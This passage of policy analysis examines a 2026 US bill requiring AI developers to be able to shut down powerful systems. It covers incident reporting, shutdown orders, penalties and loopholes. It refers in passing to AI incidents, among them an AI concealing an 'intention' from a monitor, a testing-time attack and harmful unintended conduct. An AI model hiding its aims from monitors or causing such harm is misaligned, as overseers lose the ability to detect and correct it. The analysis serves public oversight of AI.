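The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on emergency shutdown in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The incident may have sped up the bill, but it can't have inspired the published draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is time-stamped 13 July, before the public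 had heard of the intrusion.

Under the draft, a company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The draft covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing, and only companies that offer those systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Someone running a downloaded model on rented servers would have no duties under it.

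A company would have to report some incidents whatever its AI was trying to do, such as unintended conduct that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage. Other reporting requirements depend on the AI's aim. For example, a company would have to report that its AI concealed an "intention" from a monitor, but it would first have to work out that the AI had one. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that investigates less may also have less to report.

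The draft excludes anything that happens during structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the Hugging Face attack might therefore not have qualified for a shutdown order. The exclusion is meant to let researchers provoke bad behaviour safely, but it also covers tests that go beyond their intended boundaries. Limiting it to tests that stay within them would fix this.

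The draft also requires a company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of its activity, only after a shutdown order. By then the company may have deleted the logs of what the AI was doing. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. If such a law had applied to the January blackout and the government had ordered a shutdown, the developer would have had to notify the grid company as a user of its model, but nobody would have had to tell the line crews.
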